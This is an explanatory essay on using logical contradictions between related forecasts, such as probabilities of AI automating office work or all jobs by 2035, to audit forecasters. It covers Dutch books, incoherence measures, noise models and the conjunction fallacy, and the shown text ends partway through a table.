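# Using contradictions between related forecasts to audit predictions of AI progress

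## When forecasts contradict one another

A forecast of AI progress gives the probability that some milestone will arrive by some date. Experts give such forecasts in surveys, language models now produce them on request, and people read them from prices on prediction markets, where traders buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens. We usually judge forecasters by comparing their forecasts with the outcomes. For a forecast about 2035, we can't do this until 2035, when it will be too late to help anyone who relied on it. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) raise the same problem for long-range questions in general, which matter a great deal for decisions but can't be scored in time.

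Anyone can check two related forecasts against each other before the outcome is known, because the laws of probability limit which forecasts can both be right. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) gives an example from football. A model that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the 2026 World Cup must give it at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage, because a team can't win the cup without doing so. If the second number is lower, at least one of the two is wrong, but the contradiction doesn't show which. Most of the difficulty in auditing forecasts this way comes from that limit. It is easy to show that two forecasts conflict, much harder to show that the forecaster is biased, and harder still to show in which direction.

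### Two forecasts about 2035

Consider two statements about AI.

- A: by the end of 2035, AI can do all remote office work better and more cheaply than people.
- B: by the end of 2035, AI can do the work of every occupation better and more cheaply than people.

Remote office jobs are occupations, so B cannot come true without A, and B cannot be more likely than A. A forecaster who gives A 30% and B 42% has therefore made a mistake. The mistake is easy to see when the two statements are side by side, but easier to make when the questions come months apart or on different pages of a long survey.

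A and B are events that either will or will not have happened when someone checks. P(A) is the probability of A, and the conditional probability P(B given A) is the probability of B if A happens. Someone who sets P(A) at 30% and P(B given A) at 50% should give B a probability of at least 15%.

A forecast of a date answers many questions at once, one for each year ("by 2035?", "by 2036?"). Together the answers form a curve of cumulative probability, which shows the chance that the milestone has arrived by each year. In April and May 2026, for example, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel whether most of its members would agree, before 2100, that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). AGI here meant a system that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five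 times the cost of human labor. The median expert put the chance of such agreement at 80%. Assuming it happens, the median answers were a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065.

Those last three figures are conditional. To get unconditional probabilities, a person who held exactly these views would have to multiply them by 0.8, which gives 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. This person's unconditional probability of AGI therefore reaches 50% somewhere between 2050 and 2065, not in 2050. A reader who compared the conditional 50% with someone else's unconditional forecast could easily see a contradiction where there is none.

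### The rules

A consistency check is a group of logically related questions and a rule their probabilities must satisfy. Paleka and colleagues use ten such rules, and Fluri and colleagues add one for quantities that can only rise or only fall over time. The table lists the main rules, with invented numbers. C is the event that robots can do all of an electrician's work better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2035, and E is the event that AI can complete a month-long software project unaided by the end of 2028.

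| Rule | What must hold | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 30% for A goes with 70% for "people still do some remote office work better or more cheaply" |
| Paraphrase | Same event, same probability | "By the end of 2035" and "before 1 January 2036" get the same number |
| Implication | If B implies A, P(B) ≤ P(A) | Every occupation cannot be likelier than remote office work |
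| And/or | P(A) + P(C) = P(A and C) + P(A or C) | With A at 30%, C at 20% and both at 10%, "at least one" is 40% |
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 30% for A and 50% for B given A make 15% for both |
| Expected evidence | P(A) = P(A given E) × P(E) + P(A given not E) × P(not E) | With E at 50%, and A at 45% if E happens and 15% if not, A is 30% today |
| Later deadlines | P(by 2035) ≤ P(by 2040) | A milestone at 30% by 2035 cannot be at 25% by 2040 |

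The and/or rule needs four forecasts, but two are enough to limit the other two. If A is at 30% and C is at 20%, the chance of both lies between 0% and 20%, and the chance of at least one lies between 30% and 50%. The conditional rule gives another way to see the error of the forecaster who put A at 30% and B at 42%. Since B cannot happen without A, "A and B" is the same event as B, so P(B given A) would have to be 0.42 divided by 0.30, or 140%.

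Under the expected-evidence rule, today's probability is a weighted average of the probabilities the forecaster would hold after good news and after bad news, so it must lie between them. Someone who gives A 30% today, but would say 45% if E happened and 35% if it did not, has broken the rule whatever the chance of E. Their forecast should already be higher. People often state the rule as a maxim that a forecaster who updates properly cannot predict the direction of their next update. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023 2026* (2026) repeats the maxim next to a record in which everyone who revised their timeline between January and April 2026 moved it earlier, after a year in which nearly all revisions had moved timelines later. This pattern need not violate the rule, because the rule concerns what each person expected before the news came, and people who react to the same news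 tend to move together.

The rule about deadlines is also a case of implication, since anything that has happened by 2035 has also happened by 2040. Fluri and colleagues apply the same idea to quantities. A consistent forecaster cannot predict a slower men's 100-metre world record for a later year, or a smaller total number of people who have climbed Everest. In AI, the best score any model has ever reached on a fixed benchmark would likewise never fall.

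These checks work only if the questions are related in the way the rule assumes. Fluri and colleagues checked their computer-written paraphrases by hand and still allow that a few might plausibly be read as describing different events. Forecasts can also be correlated without being logically linked. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that people who expected high-level machine intelligence (unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers) before 2030 also tended to forecast faster gains on benchmarks. But someone who thinks benchmarks are a poor guide to high-level machine intelligence can coherently expect it to arrive late despite fast benchmark gains.

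### Coherence and the Dutch book

A set of probabilities is coherent, or consistent, if at least one probability distribution could produce it. For A and B, there are three possible outcomes by the end of 2035: neither happens, only A happens, or both happen. In any distribution, each outcome has a probability of at least zero, and the three add up to 100%. The probability of both is P(B), and the probability of only A is P(A) minus P(B). With A at 30% and B at 42%, the probability of only A would be minus 12%, so no distribution fits. If the two numbers were swapped, the probabilities would be 58% for neither, 12% for only A and 30% for both, so the forecasts would be coherent.

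The same contradiction would also lose the forecaster money in a bet. Suppose the forecaster will buy or sell, at the stated probability, a ticket that pays $1 if an event happens. A bettor buys a ticket on A from the forecaster for 30 cents and sells the forecaster a ticket on B for 42 cents. The forecaster is down 12 cents at the start and can't recover it, whichever events happen.

| By the end of 2035 | Prices of the tickets | Ticket on A | Ticket on B | Forecaster's result |
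|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | −$0.12 | 0 | 0 | −$0.12 |
| A alone | −$0.12 | −$1 | 0 | −$1.12 |
| Both | −$0.12 | −$1 | +$1 | −$0.12 |

A set of bets like this, made at the forecaster's own probabilities and losing the forecaster money in every possible outcome, is called a Dutch book. Bruno de Finetti, an Italian mathematician, proved in 1937 that for any finite list of events whose logical relations are known, the stated probabilities are coherent exactly when no Dutch book against them exists. The result also covers conditional forecasts, which are treated as bets that the parties call off, with the price refunded, if the condition fails.

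Both directions of the theorem matter. If coherent numbers sometimes allowed a Dutch book, as incoherent ones always do, a Dutch book would not prove that the numbers behind it were incoherent. The philosopher Hájek, in *Dutch Book Arguments*, calls the usual argument's failure to rule this out a "gaping loophole" and credits John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman with closing it independently in 1955. Andrews (2026) concludes in *Revealed Rationality* that once a set of answers passes the complete test, no further check on the same answers can find an incoherence. The rules in the table are a convenient selection from that test, so passing a few of them guarantees much less.

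Philosophers' objections to Dutch book arguments matter less for an audit of forecasts, which needs only the mathematics, than for judging whether a person is rational. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* points out that an incoherent person need not lose any money. They can refuse to bet, or meet a bookmaker who takes the wrong side and hands them a sure gain. It is also not obvious that a person's degree of belief equals the price at which they would bet. Hájek adds that a sure loss is not the worst kind of mistake, since losing a penny for certain is better than a 99.9% chance of losing a million dollars. These are good objections to the claim that incoherent people are irrational, but an audit can use imaginary bets, and the 12-cent profit still shows that 30% and 42% are inconsistent. How best to turn such a profit into a measure is a separate question.

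### Accuracy, calibration and bias

Coherence is how well forecasts fit with one another, while accuracy is how well they fit what happens. The most common measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the stated probabilities and the outcomes, where an outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A lower score is better. If A is true and B is false at the end of 2035, the forecaster who gave A 30% and B 42% scores (0.30 − 1)² = 0.49 on A and (0.42 − 0)² = 0.18 on B, for a mean of about 0.33.

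Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, devised his score at the US Weather Bureau to stop forecasters from "playing the system" by announcing something other than what they believed. His version added the squared errors for rain and for no rain, so it ran from 0 to 2. The version usually used today for yes-or-no questions counts only one of those errors and runs from 0 to 1. In his sample of ten forecasts, it rained three times and the forecaster scored 0.19 on the original scale. Someone who had said 30% every time would have scored 0.42.

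The second, lazy forecaster is perfectly calibrated. Calibration means that stated probabilities match frequencies, so events given 70% happen 70% of the time, and here the events given 30% happened three times in ten. Brier saw that calibration alone does not make forecasts useful. The most useful forecasts are near 0% or 100% and turn out right, and a forecaster who always says 30% never makes one. Measuring calibration also takes many settled questions. If a forecast gives one milestone in 2035 a 30% chance, neither outcome can show whether that forecast was well calibrated.

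Bias is error that leans the same way across many questions, whereas noise varies from answer to answer. Bias cannot be detected from a single contradiction. The forecaster who gives 30% for A (office work) and 42% for B (full automation) has a 12-point conflict whatever the right forecasts are. If the best-informed forecast today would be 60% for A and 42% for B, the forecaster is too sceptical about office work. If it would be 30% and 10%, the forecaster is far too bullish about full automation.

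### Coherent forecasters who know nothing

A forecaster who is certain of one fully specified future will pass every consistency check, however implausible that future is. Someone might be certain that on 1 March 2031 a single machine in Reykjavik will take over every job on Earth, and that AI will not change at all before then. They would give A and B 100% and any AI milestone with a deadline before that day 0%. These forecasts cannot contradict one another because they all come from a single probability distribution, which puts all its weight on one future. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) makes the same point with a forecaster who is sure that all stock prices will rise by exactly 150%.

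The other case, probably more common, is a forecaster who has no idea about A and answers 50% to both A and "not A". These answers correctly add up to 100%. Paleka and colleagues note that answering 50% to everything passes the negation, paraphrase and expected-evidence checks. It also passes the implication check and the and/or rule. It fails the conditional rule, because 50% for A and 50% for B given A make 25% for both, and this forecaster would again say 50%. Paleka and colleagues expect that passing a wide variety of checks is hard without a consistent picture of the world. That seems right, but a consistent picture can still be wrong, as it is for the believer in the Reykjavik machine.

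An incoherent forecaster can even be more accurate than coherent ones. Suppose that by the end of 2035 neither A nor B has happened. The incoherent forecaster, who gave 30% and 42%, has a Brier score of 0.13 over the two questions. The one who said 50% to both has 0.25, and the one who was certain of the machine has 1, the worst possible score. If both events had happened, the order would be reversed. The incoherent forecaster would still have scored slightly better in any of the three outcomes by giving 36% to both A and B.

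## Measuring the size of a contradiction

The forecaster who gives 30% to A (AI can do all remote office work) and 42% to B (AI can do the work of every occupation) fails a test of coherence, because B implies A. Almost everyone else fails such tests too, so a yes-or-no test is useless for telling forecasters apart. Someone who thinks three companies are equally likely to win a race, and writes 33% for each, has probabilities that add up to only 99%. Paleka and colleagues imagine an election model that gives a candidate 48% with one random seed and 50% with another. Strictly speaking, the model contradicts itself, but such a small difference is no reason to discard it.

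Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, show how badly a strict test of coherence works. They trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activity, to estimate how strongly twelve models supported various factual statements, both alone and given another statement. For every model and subject, at most 0.21% of the pairs they measured were exactly coherent. But the typical pair was close to coherent. The median correction needed was 1.5 percentage points per number for statements about where cities are, 5.2 for medical statements and 6.2 for word definitions. The same thing happens with forecasts, so an audit needs to measure how large a contradiction is.

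### Guaranteed profit per dollar staked

The bettor who bought a $1 ticket on A and sold a $1 ticket on B made a sure 12 cents. With $1,000 tickets, the same two forecasts would have yielded $120. A sure gain can always be scaled up like this, as De Bona and Staffel (2021) note in *Updating Incoherent Credences*, so its size measures the contradiction only when the stakes are limited. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (1998), in *Two Measures of Incoherence*, divided the sure loss by the money at risk, which expresses incoherence as a rate of return. The bettor here can lose at most 30 cents on the first ticket and 58 cents on the second, so 12 cents is a return of about 14%. The same 12 cents is about 11% of the $1.12 that the forecaster puts at risk.

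Andrews and Sarkar instead divide by the total face value of the tickets. They first split the future into atoms, the most detailed outcomes that the answers to the questions can distinguish. There are three atoms for A and B. An event matrix then records whether each event happens in each atom, with 1 for yes and 0 for no.

| | Neither | A alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 |

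The bettor chooses a stake for each event, positive to buy a ticket and negative to sell one. In each atom, the profit is the stake on A times (the entry for A − 0.30), plus the stake on B times (the entry for B − 0.42). The absolute values of the stakes may add up to at most $1, and the bettor tries to maximize the lowest of the three profits. This is a linear program, which standard software solves exactly.

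The solution is to buy a 50-cent ticket on A for 15 cents and sell a 50-cent ticket on B for 21 cents. The bettor is then 6 cents ahead and, as with the $1 tickets, can't end up with less whatever happens. The arbitrage profit, the largest gain the bettor can guarantee, is therefore 0.06 per dollar staked.

The same number also measures how far the forecaster would have to move to become coherent. The two forecasts are 12 points apart and must be equal, so at least one has to change by 6 points or more. Moving both to 36% changes each by exactly 6 points. Andrews and Sarkar prove that the guaranteed profit always equals the largest change to any single forecast, when the coherent forecasts are chosen to make that largest change as small as possible.

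To show that the bettor can't guarantee a profit of more than 6 cents per $1 staked, suppose some coherent set of forecasts differs from the stated ones by at most 6 points on every question. Because the set is coherent, it comes from a probability distribution. Under that distribution, the bettor's average profit on each bet is at most 6% of the stake, so the average profit on $1 staked in total is at most 6 cents. A guaranteed profit can't be larger than the average profit. The other half of the proof, that some set of bets guarantees a profit of 6 cents, follows from the minimax theorem of game theory.

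With more questions, the adjustment is spread across them. In one of their examples, a language model gave a 40.00% chance that a stock's return would fall in one range, 38.33% for the adjacent range, and 81.67% for the two ranges together. The first two probabilities add up to 3.34 points less than the third. A bettor who splits a dollar equally over the three tickets is guaranteed a profit of 1.1 cents, and moving each of the three probabilities by 1.1 points would remove the contradiction.

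Thinking in adjustments also shows how much incoherence rounding can cause. Rounding to whole percentages moves each number by at most half a percentage point, so rounding alone cannot produce a profit above 0.005, and the 0.06 for A and B must have some other cause.

The drawback is that only the worst contradiction counts. If our forecaster made the same 12-point mistake about ten other, unrelated pairs of milestones, the arbitrage profit would still be 0.06. De Bona and Staffel prefer to cap each bet at $1 and leave the total uncapped. The profit then equals the sum of all the adjustments, 0.12 for one pair and 1.32 for eleven. That seems to be a better measure for a forecaster with many contradictions, though it can make forecasters look worse simply because they answered more questions.

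### Profit against a market that moves its prices

Paleka and colleagues need no cap on the stakes because their prices move against the bettor. They treat the forecaster's probabilities as the opening prices of a logarithmic market maker, an automated trader that raises a price as people buy and lowers it as they sell. Someone who moves the price of an event from p to r gets ln r − ln p if the event happens and ln(1 − r) − ln(1 − p) if it doesn't. One of these amounts is always negative, so a single trade always risks a loss. The bettor can choose new prices that bring a profit in every outcome only when the opening prices contradict each other. Paleka and colleagues measure the contradiction by the largest profit the bettor can guarantee.

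For an event at p and its negation at q, it comes to

V = −2 ln( √(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q) ).

This score is zero when p and q add up to 100%. It is about 0.0001 for 50% and 51%, and about 0.01 for 50% and 60%. Paleka and colleagues count a check as failed if it scores 0.01 or more. They compare that threshold to giving the Republicans and the Democrats a combined 110% chance of winning the same election.

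For A and B, the bettor does best by moving both prices to the same level, about 35.8%. If both events happen, the bettor gains 0.176 on A and loses 0.160 on B. If neither happens, the bettor loses 0.086 on A and gains 0.102 on B. The bettor makes a net profit of about 0.016 in both cases, and more if only A happens. The formula for this case is −2 ln(√(0.30 × 0.42) + √(0.70 × 0.58)), and the pair fails.

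The measure also covers conditional forecasts. If the condition never comes true, the conditional question produces no gain or loss. The forecaster who answers 50% to everything breaks the conditional rule and scores 0.069 on it, about seven times the threshold.

Logarithms respond to ratios, so the score rises faster near 0% and 100%. Moving a price from 50% to 54% multiplies it by 1.08, while moving it from 1% to 5% multiplies it by five. *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs* (Hess and Levine, 2024) measures incoherence as the distance to the nearest coherent forecasts. One of its distances, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, gives exactly the market profit for unconditional questions. For an event with probability near p and its negation, the paper shows that if the two forecasts' sum differs from 100% by a small gap g, this distance is roughly g² / (4p(1 − p)). The divisor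 is 1 at 50% and about 0.04 at 1%, so the same very small gap gives a distance about 25 times as large at 1%.

This makes sense because 1% and 5% are very different answers about a catastrophe, but it also makes the measure sensitive to rounding. A forecaster who believes the probability is about 0.5% could round it to 0% for one wording of a question and 1% for another, which would score just over 0.01 and fail.

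### Allowing for noise

Paleka and colleagues use their frequentist measure to test whether a contradiction is larger than random noise alone would produce. For example, a forecaster with a good simulator of the world might estimate the probability of A by running the simulator 400 times and counting how often A happened, then estimate the probability of B from 400 new runs. Both answers come from the same simulator, but they can still contradict each other by chance.

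For A and B, the measure divides the gap by a quantity that reflects how much such answers vary:

0.12 / √(0.30 × 0.70 + 0.42 × 0.58) = 0.178.

I have left out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. With 400 runs per question, one standard deviation is 0.05 on this scale, so the answers are about 3.6 standard deviations from agreement. Paleka and colleagues allow up to 2.58 standard deviations, or 0.129 on the scale. For a rule like negation, where the answers can miss in either direction, chance alone would produce a larger gap about once in a hundred checks.

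Paleka and colleagues assumed 400 runs so that this test would fail roughly the same pairs as the market test. They did not estimate how noisy any real forecaster is. With 100 runs, our forecaster's answers would be only 1.8 standard deviations apart, and the pair would pass.

If an auditor can repeat the questions, a better method is to measure the noise directly. *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* (Kato, 2026) cites such an audit of Jev, a commercial model that sorts inputs into categories and returns probabilities. Jev's probabilities for "the label is X" and "the label is not X" should have added up to 100%, but they missed by 6.4 percentage points on average, about five times the noise between repeated calls. Noise can't explain an average gap that large, even though many of the individual gaps must have been small. This method is mostly unavailable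 for human experts, because they rarely answer the same survey question twice.

### The plain gap

The simplest measure is the amount by which the answers violate the rule, which is 0.12 for A and B, or 0.0144 when squared. For an event and its negation, Hess and Levine show that the squared gap also measures the distance to the nearest coherent forecasts, because it equals twice the sum of the squared adjustments needed to reach them.

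Paleka and colleagues object that the plain gap treats forecasts of 50% and 60% for an event and its negation the same as forecasts of 89% and 1%, since each pair's sum is ten points from 100%. Their market measure gives 0.010 for the first pair and 0.057 for the second. They also point out that there is no obvious way to add up scores from different rules. A five-point miss in a product of two forecasts is not equivalent to a five-point miss in a sum of four, whereas profits from different checks are all in the same unit.

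The table compares the measures on three pairs of forecasts. In each pair, the second number is the probability given to the narrower event, so it should be no higher than the first. The last two pairs have the same four-point gap.

| Measure | 30% and 42% | 50% and 54% | 1% and 5% | Fails from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gap | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.04 | no set limit |
| Squared gap | 0.0144 | 0.0016 | 0.0016 | no set limit |
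| Arbitrage profit per dollar staked | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.02 | no set limit |
| Logarithmic-market profit | 0.016 | 0.0016 | 0.016 | 0.01 |
| Frequentist measure | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.129 |

The first three measures don't distinguish the four-point gap near 50% from the one near 1%. Under the other two, the gap near 50% passes and the one near 1% fails, and the market measure rates the gap between 1% and 5% as about as bad as one between 30% and 42%. The right choice of measure depends on what the forecasts are for. If a government multiplies the probability of a disaster by its cost, raising the probability from 1% to 5% makes the result five times as large. A gap of a few points near 50% matters more to a reader who only wants to know whether a milestone is more likely than not. For an audit of AI forecasts, which include many small probabilities of very bad outcomes, it seems sensible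 to report the plain gap alongside one of the two measures that are sensitive to differences between small probabilities.

### Selected rules and whole sets

Most audits check a few rules. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) test language models on questions from ForecastBench, a public forecasting benchmark. One question is whether a coming Spider-Man film will score at least 95% on the review site Rotten Tomatoes. They check the paraphrase and implication rules, and whether the probabilities of outcomes that exclude each other and cover every case add up to 100%. They ask each question in a separate chat, then ask them all in one chat. The single chat is an easier test because its earlier answers are in the model's context.

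Selected checks can miss a contradiction that involves more questions than any one of them covers. Suppose someone gives a 40% chance that an American company will be the first to achieve A, 40% that a Chinese one will, and 40% that a European one will. Any two of these add up to 80%, so every check on a pair passes, but all three add up to 120%. The linear program finds the contradiction because it tests the whole set. The bettor sells a ticket on each outcome that pays a third of a dollar, collects 40 cents in total, and pays out at most 33. The audit of Jev that Kato cites found the same kind of excess, with the probabilities of three mutually exclusive labels adding up to 114% on average.

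Testing all the forecasts together can take a lot of computation, because the number of atoms can double with each new question. Ten logically unrelated yes-or-no questions have 1,024 atoms, and thirty have more than a billion. Checking each rule separately keeps the calculations small, and when a check fails, the auditor knows which rule the forecaster broke.

With either method, the score depends on which questions are asked. Someone who has answered only A, with 30%, has an arbitrage profit of zero. Adding B at 42% raises it to 0.06. If the same person gives 20% to "A but not B", the two parts of A add up to 62%, while A itself is at 30%, and the profit rises to 0.107. The profit can rise this way without the forecaster changing their mind about anything. Adding questions can't lower the arbitrage profit, because the bettor can ignore the new tickets. An average over separate checks can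 rise or fall, since adding many easy checks lowers it.

Scores from different question sets are not comparable, because a survey respondent who answers two questions has fewer chances to contradict themselves than one who answers thirty. A lower score therefore doesn't mean that the respondent thinks more clearly. Andrews and Sarkar could rank fifteen models because all fifteen answered the same questions, and even that ranking might change with other questions.

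### Large contradictions between calibrated answers

Two forecasts can contradict each other even when each is perfectly calibrated, so a score of 0.06 doesn't mean "these forecasts are off by about 6 points". Kato gives an example, which is easiest to picture with weather. Suppose it rains on half of all days. When asked whether it will rain, a forecaster says 100% on the days when it does and 0% on the others. When asked whether it will stay dry, the same forecaster always says 50%. Both sets of answers are perfectly calibrated, because it rains on all the 100% days and none of the 0% days, and half of the 50% days stay dry. Yet the two answers contradict each other by 50 points every day, and the arbitrage profit is 0.25.

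Averaging over many cases doesn't remove the problem. Kato constructs another set of answers whose average distance from coherence is 3/16, or about 19 points per answer. Without outcomes, an auditor can prove an average calibration error of only 1/16, a third as much. This error is an average over the group of questions, and the auditor can't attribute it to any one question without assumptions about the others.

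## From a contradiction to its cause

As Kato's rain forecaster shows, the size of a contradiction is a poor guide to the error behind it. An auditor usually wants to know something else anyway, which is whether the forecaster leans one way about AI. Take again the forecaster who gives 30% to A (by the end of 2035, AI can do all remote office work better and more cheaply than people) and 42% to B (the same for every occupation). To conclude that this forecaster is too bullish, an auditor has to argue in four steps:

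1. The two questions are logically related, because B can't happen without A.
2. The forecaster's answers break the rule for that relation.
3. At least one of the answers is therefore wrong.
4. The forecaster is therefore biased, in a direction the auditor can name.

If the auditor has interpreted the questions correctly and one person gave both answers, at least one answer is wrong. The auditor needs more evidence to attribute the contradiction to bias, because several different causes produce contradictions that look the same.

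### The smallest error that fits

Call a forecast right if it makes the best use of everything known today. Right forecasts are coherent, and the arbitrage profit of 0.06 means that reaching any coherent pair takes a change of at least 6 points in one of the two answers. So at least one answer is off by 6 points or more. That is all the contradiction proves about the size of the error, and it leaves the direction open:

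| Right forecasts for A and B | Error in the 30% for A | Error in the 42% for B |
|---|---|---|
| 36% and 36% | 6 points too low | 6 points too high |
| 80% and 70% | 50 points too low | 28 points too low |
| 5% and 2% | 25 points too high | 40 points too high |

If the right forecasts for A and B are 80% and 70%, the forecaster is far too sceptical about AI, and if they are 5% and 2%, far too bullish. Whatever the right forecasts are, B is at least 12 points too high relative to A, but the contradiction doesn't show whether the forecaster expects AI to progress too quickly or too slowly.

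The true error can be much larger than the minimum. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, asked students how many seven-letter words ending in "-ing" they expected on four pages of a novel. They asked other students about seven-letter words with "n" as the sixth letter. All the "-ing" words have an "n" there, yet the median estimates were 13.4 for "-ing" and 4.7 for the wider group. Dividing the ratio of the two estimates by about three would remove the contradiction. But the students surely knew other words in the wider group, such as "present" and "content". If they thought half of the wider group ended in "-ing", the ratio was wrong by a factor of about six.

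### Noise that doesn't cancel out

We tend to think of noise as harmless in the long run, because errors in opposite directions cancel. Costello and Watts (2012), in *Surprisingly Rational*, describe a kind that doesn't. In their model, people estimate the probability of an event by going through cases in memory and counting those in which it happened. Each time they check a case, there is a small chance d that they misread it, taking a yes for a no or a no for a yes. If the event happened in a share P of the cases, the count includes (1 − d)P from correctly read yeses and d(1 − P) from misread noes. On average, the stated probability is the sum of the two:

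(1 − 2d)P + d.

When an event is rare, there are more chances to misread a no as a yes than a yes as a no, so its estimated probability comes out too high. For the same reason, the estimate for a very likely event comes out too low, while an estimate for an event at exactly 50% stays there.

Nobody remembers AI taking over office work, but Costello and Watts treat misread memories as only one possible source of noise, and the arithmetic is the same for imagined cases. Suppose a person would, without any noise, give A a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2030 and a 20% chance of arriving in the five years after that, which makes 30% by the end of 2035. If d is 0.1, this person will on average report 18%, 26% and 34% instead. The forecasts for the two periods now add up to 44%, 10 points more than the forecast for the whole time. With n periods, the excess would be (n − 1)d.

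The noise has nothing to do with AI, and would inflate the probabilities of two unlikely routes to a drought in the same way. An auditor who saw only the 18% and the 26% might still think this person was too excited about AI. Across many questions the noise pushes forecasts towards 50%, so it counts as a bias under the usual definition, but whether it makes a forecaster look bullish or sceptical depends on which questions the auditor picked.

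Costello and Watts also found a way to test for this noise. By the and/or rule, P(A) + P(C) − P(A and C) − P(A or C) should be zero for any two events. Two of the terms are positive and two are negative, so the noise cancels. In the earlier example, C was the event that robots can do all of an electrician's work. The coherent forecasts were 30% for A, 20% for C, 10% for both and 40% for at least one. With d at 0.1, they become 34%, 26%, 18% and 42%. All four numbers change, but 34 + 26 still equals 18 + 42.

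Costello and Watts tested this on people with an experiment in which 83 participants estimated the probabilities of twelve pairs of weather events in Ireland. For example, they estimated how often the weather is cloudy, cold, cloudy and cold, and cloudy or cold. In 49% of cases, a participant gave two events together a higher probability than one of them alone. The balanced sum still averaged 0.66 on a scale of 0 to 100, with a standard deviation of 27. It varied widely between cases but had almost no bias in either direction, even though in the model noise pulls each single answer towards 50%.

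In a second experiment, with 66 participants, the same sum averaged −3.90 and another balanced sum averaged 3.82. Costello and Watts pool the two to get −0.01, but each was almost four points from zero. An auditor therefore shouldn't make much of a balanced sum that is a few points from zero. The unbalanced sums in this experiment fit the model well. Sums with one extra positive term, which should equal d, all had similar values, and sums with two extra terms were about twice as high. Participants whose unbalanced sums implied more noise also more often rated a combination as more probable than one of its parts (a correlation of 0.57).

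However, a balanced sum of zero doesn't rule out a bias about AI, because any error that adds the same amount to all four answers cancels out. A forecaster who inflates the probability of every AI milestone by ten points would also average zero, as would one who answers 50% to everything. A sum that leans the same way over many sets of questions is more useful, because noise of equal size in every answer can't explain it.

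The model also limits how often noise can put B above A. On average, the answer for B is no higher than the answer for A, so at most half of a group should get the order wrong. This limit can fail if the harder question is noisier. Suppose a person's noise-free forecasts are 10% for A and 5% for B, with d at 0.1 for A and 0.2 for B. Their average answers are then 18% and 23%. They would repeatedly put B above A even though their underlying beliefs are coherent, and averaging their answers wouldn't correct the order.

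### Caution that looks like noise

In *The Bayesian Sampler*, Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020) get the same average answers from a forecaster who makes no counting mistakes. Suppose you want to estimate your chance of hitting a coconut at a village fair, and you imagine one throw, which hits. It would be rash to conclude that you'll hit it 100% of the time. A more careful person adds some made-up hits and misses to the count before working out the share of hits. Adding one of each gives two hits in three throws, or 67%.

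A person who imagines N cases and adds β made-up successes and β made-up failures will estimate, on average, N/(N + 2β) × P + β/(N + 2β). This is Costello and Watts's formula with d = β/(N + 2β). If someone imagines eight futures and adds one success and one failure, d is 0.1, so on average they report the same 18%, 26% and 34% as the noisy forecaster.

Of the two explanations, only misread memories imply a defect in the forecaster. The adjustment makes estimates from small samples more accurate, as long as the assumed prior isn't too far off. Zhu and colleagues regard the incoherence as a drawback that comes with that accuracy. They expect some incoherence even without the adjustment, because a person who imagines new cases for each question won't give answers that fit together exactly.

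The two models differ on conditional forecasts. In the noise model, a person works out P(B given A) from two noisy counts. In the sampler model, they estimate it like any other probability. Zhu and colleagues tested this difference in two experiments, and the average answers fitted the sampler model better. An auditor who has only forecasts of single events and their combinations can't use averages to tell a noisy forecaster from a careful one.

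Early chatbots showed the same pattern. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of LLaMA-2 on 24 pairs of events, half about the weather in England and half about politics and society, including whether generative AI would be a trillion-dollar market by 2025. They asked for the probability of each event, of the combinations with "and" and "or", and of each event without the other, then repeated the questions five times. As with people, sums with more positive than negative terms came out too high, and the excess grew with the number of extra positive terms. Repeated answers varied most when they were near 50%. Larger models deviated less, but no model's estimates were coherent.

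Zhu and Griffiths prefer the sampler model for theoretical reasons about how language models learn, but grant that their results can't show which of the two models is right. The language models they tested date from 2023, so the errors of current ones may differ in size. The experiment is still a good reason to check whether a language model's forecasts have a general bias towards 50% before attributing its contradictions to its views on AI.

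### When a detail makes an event seem likelier

Psychologists know of contradictions with more specific causes. In the most famous example, Tversky and Kahneman told 142 students about Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright, and who cared deeply about discrimination and social justice as a philosophy student. They asked whether it is more probable that Linda is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Most of the students (85%) chose the second description, though every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Judging a combination of events likelier than one of its parts is called the conjunction fallacy. Tversky and Kahneman argue that people make this mistake because they judge probability by resemblance, and Linda sounds more like a feminist than like a bank teller.

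Professional forecasters do something similar when an added detail supplies a cause. In July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group gave the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other gave the probability of both a Russian invasion of Poland and such a suspension. The geometric mean of the answers was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both. Forecasters could well make the same mistake by giving a higher probability to AI automating its own research and then taking over office work than to AI taking over office work at all.

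One objection is that people understand the questions differently from the experimenter. Someone who sees "bank teller" next to "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" may take the shorter description to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist. Tversky and Kahneman tried many versions of the Linda question to rule this out. They did the same with a question about what share of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what share had had one and were over 55.

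| Version of the question | Share who put the combination higher |
|---|---|
| Linda: choose the more probable description | 85% |
| Linda: rate each description from 1 to 9 | 82% |
| Linda: "bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" | 57% |
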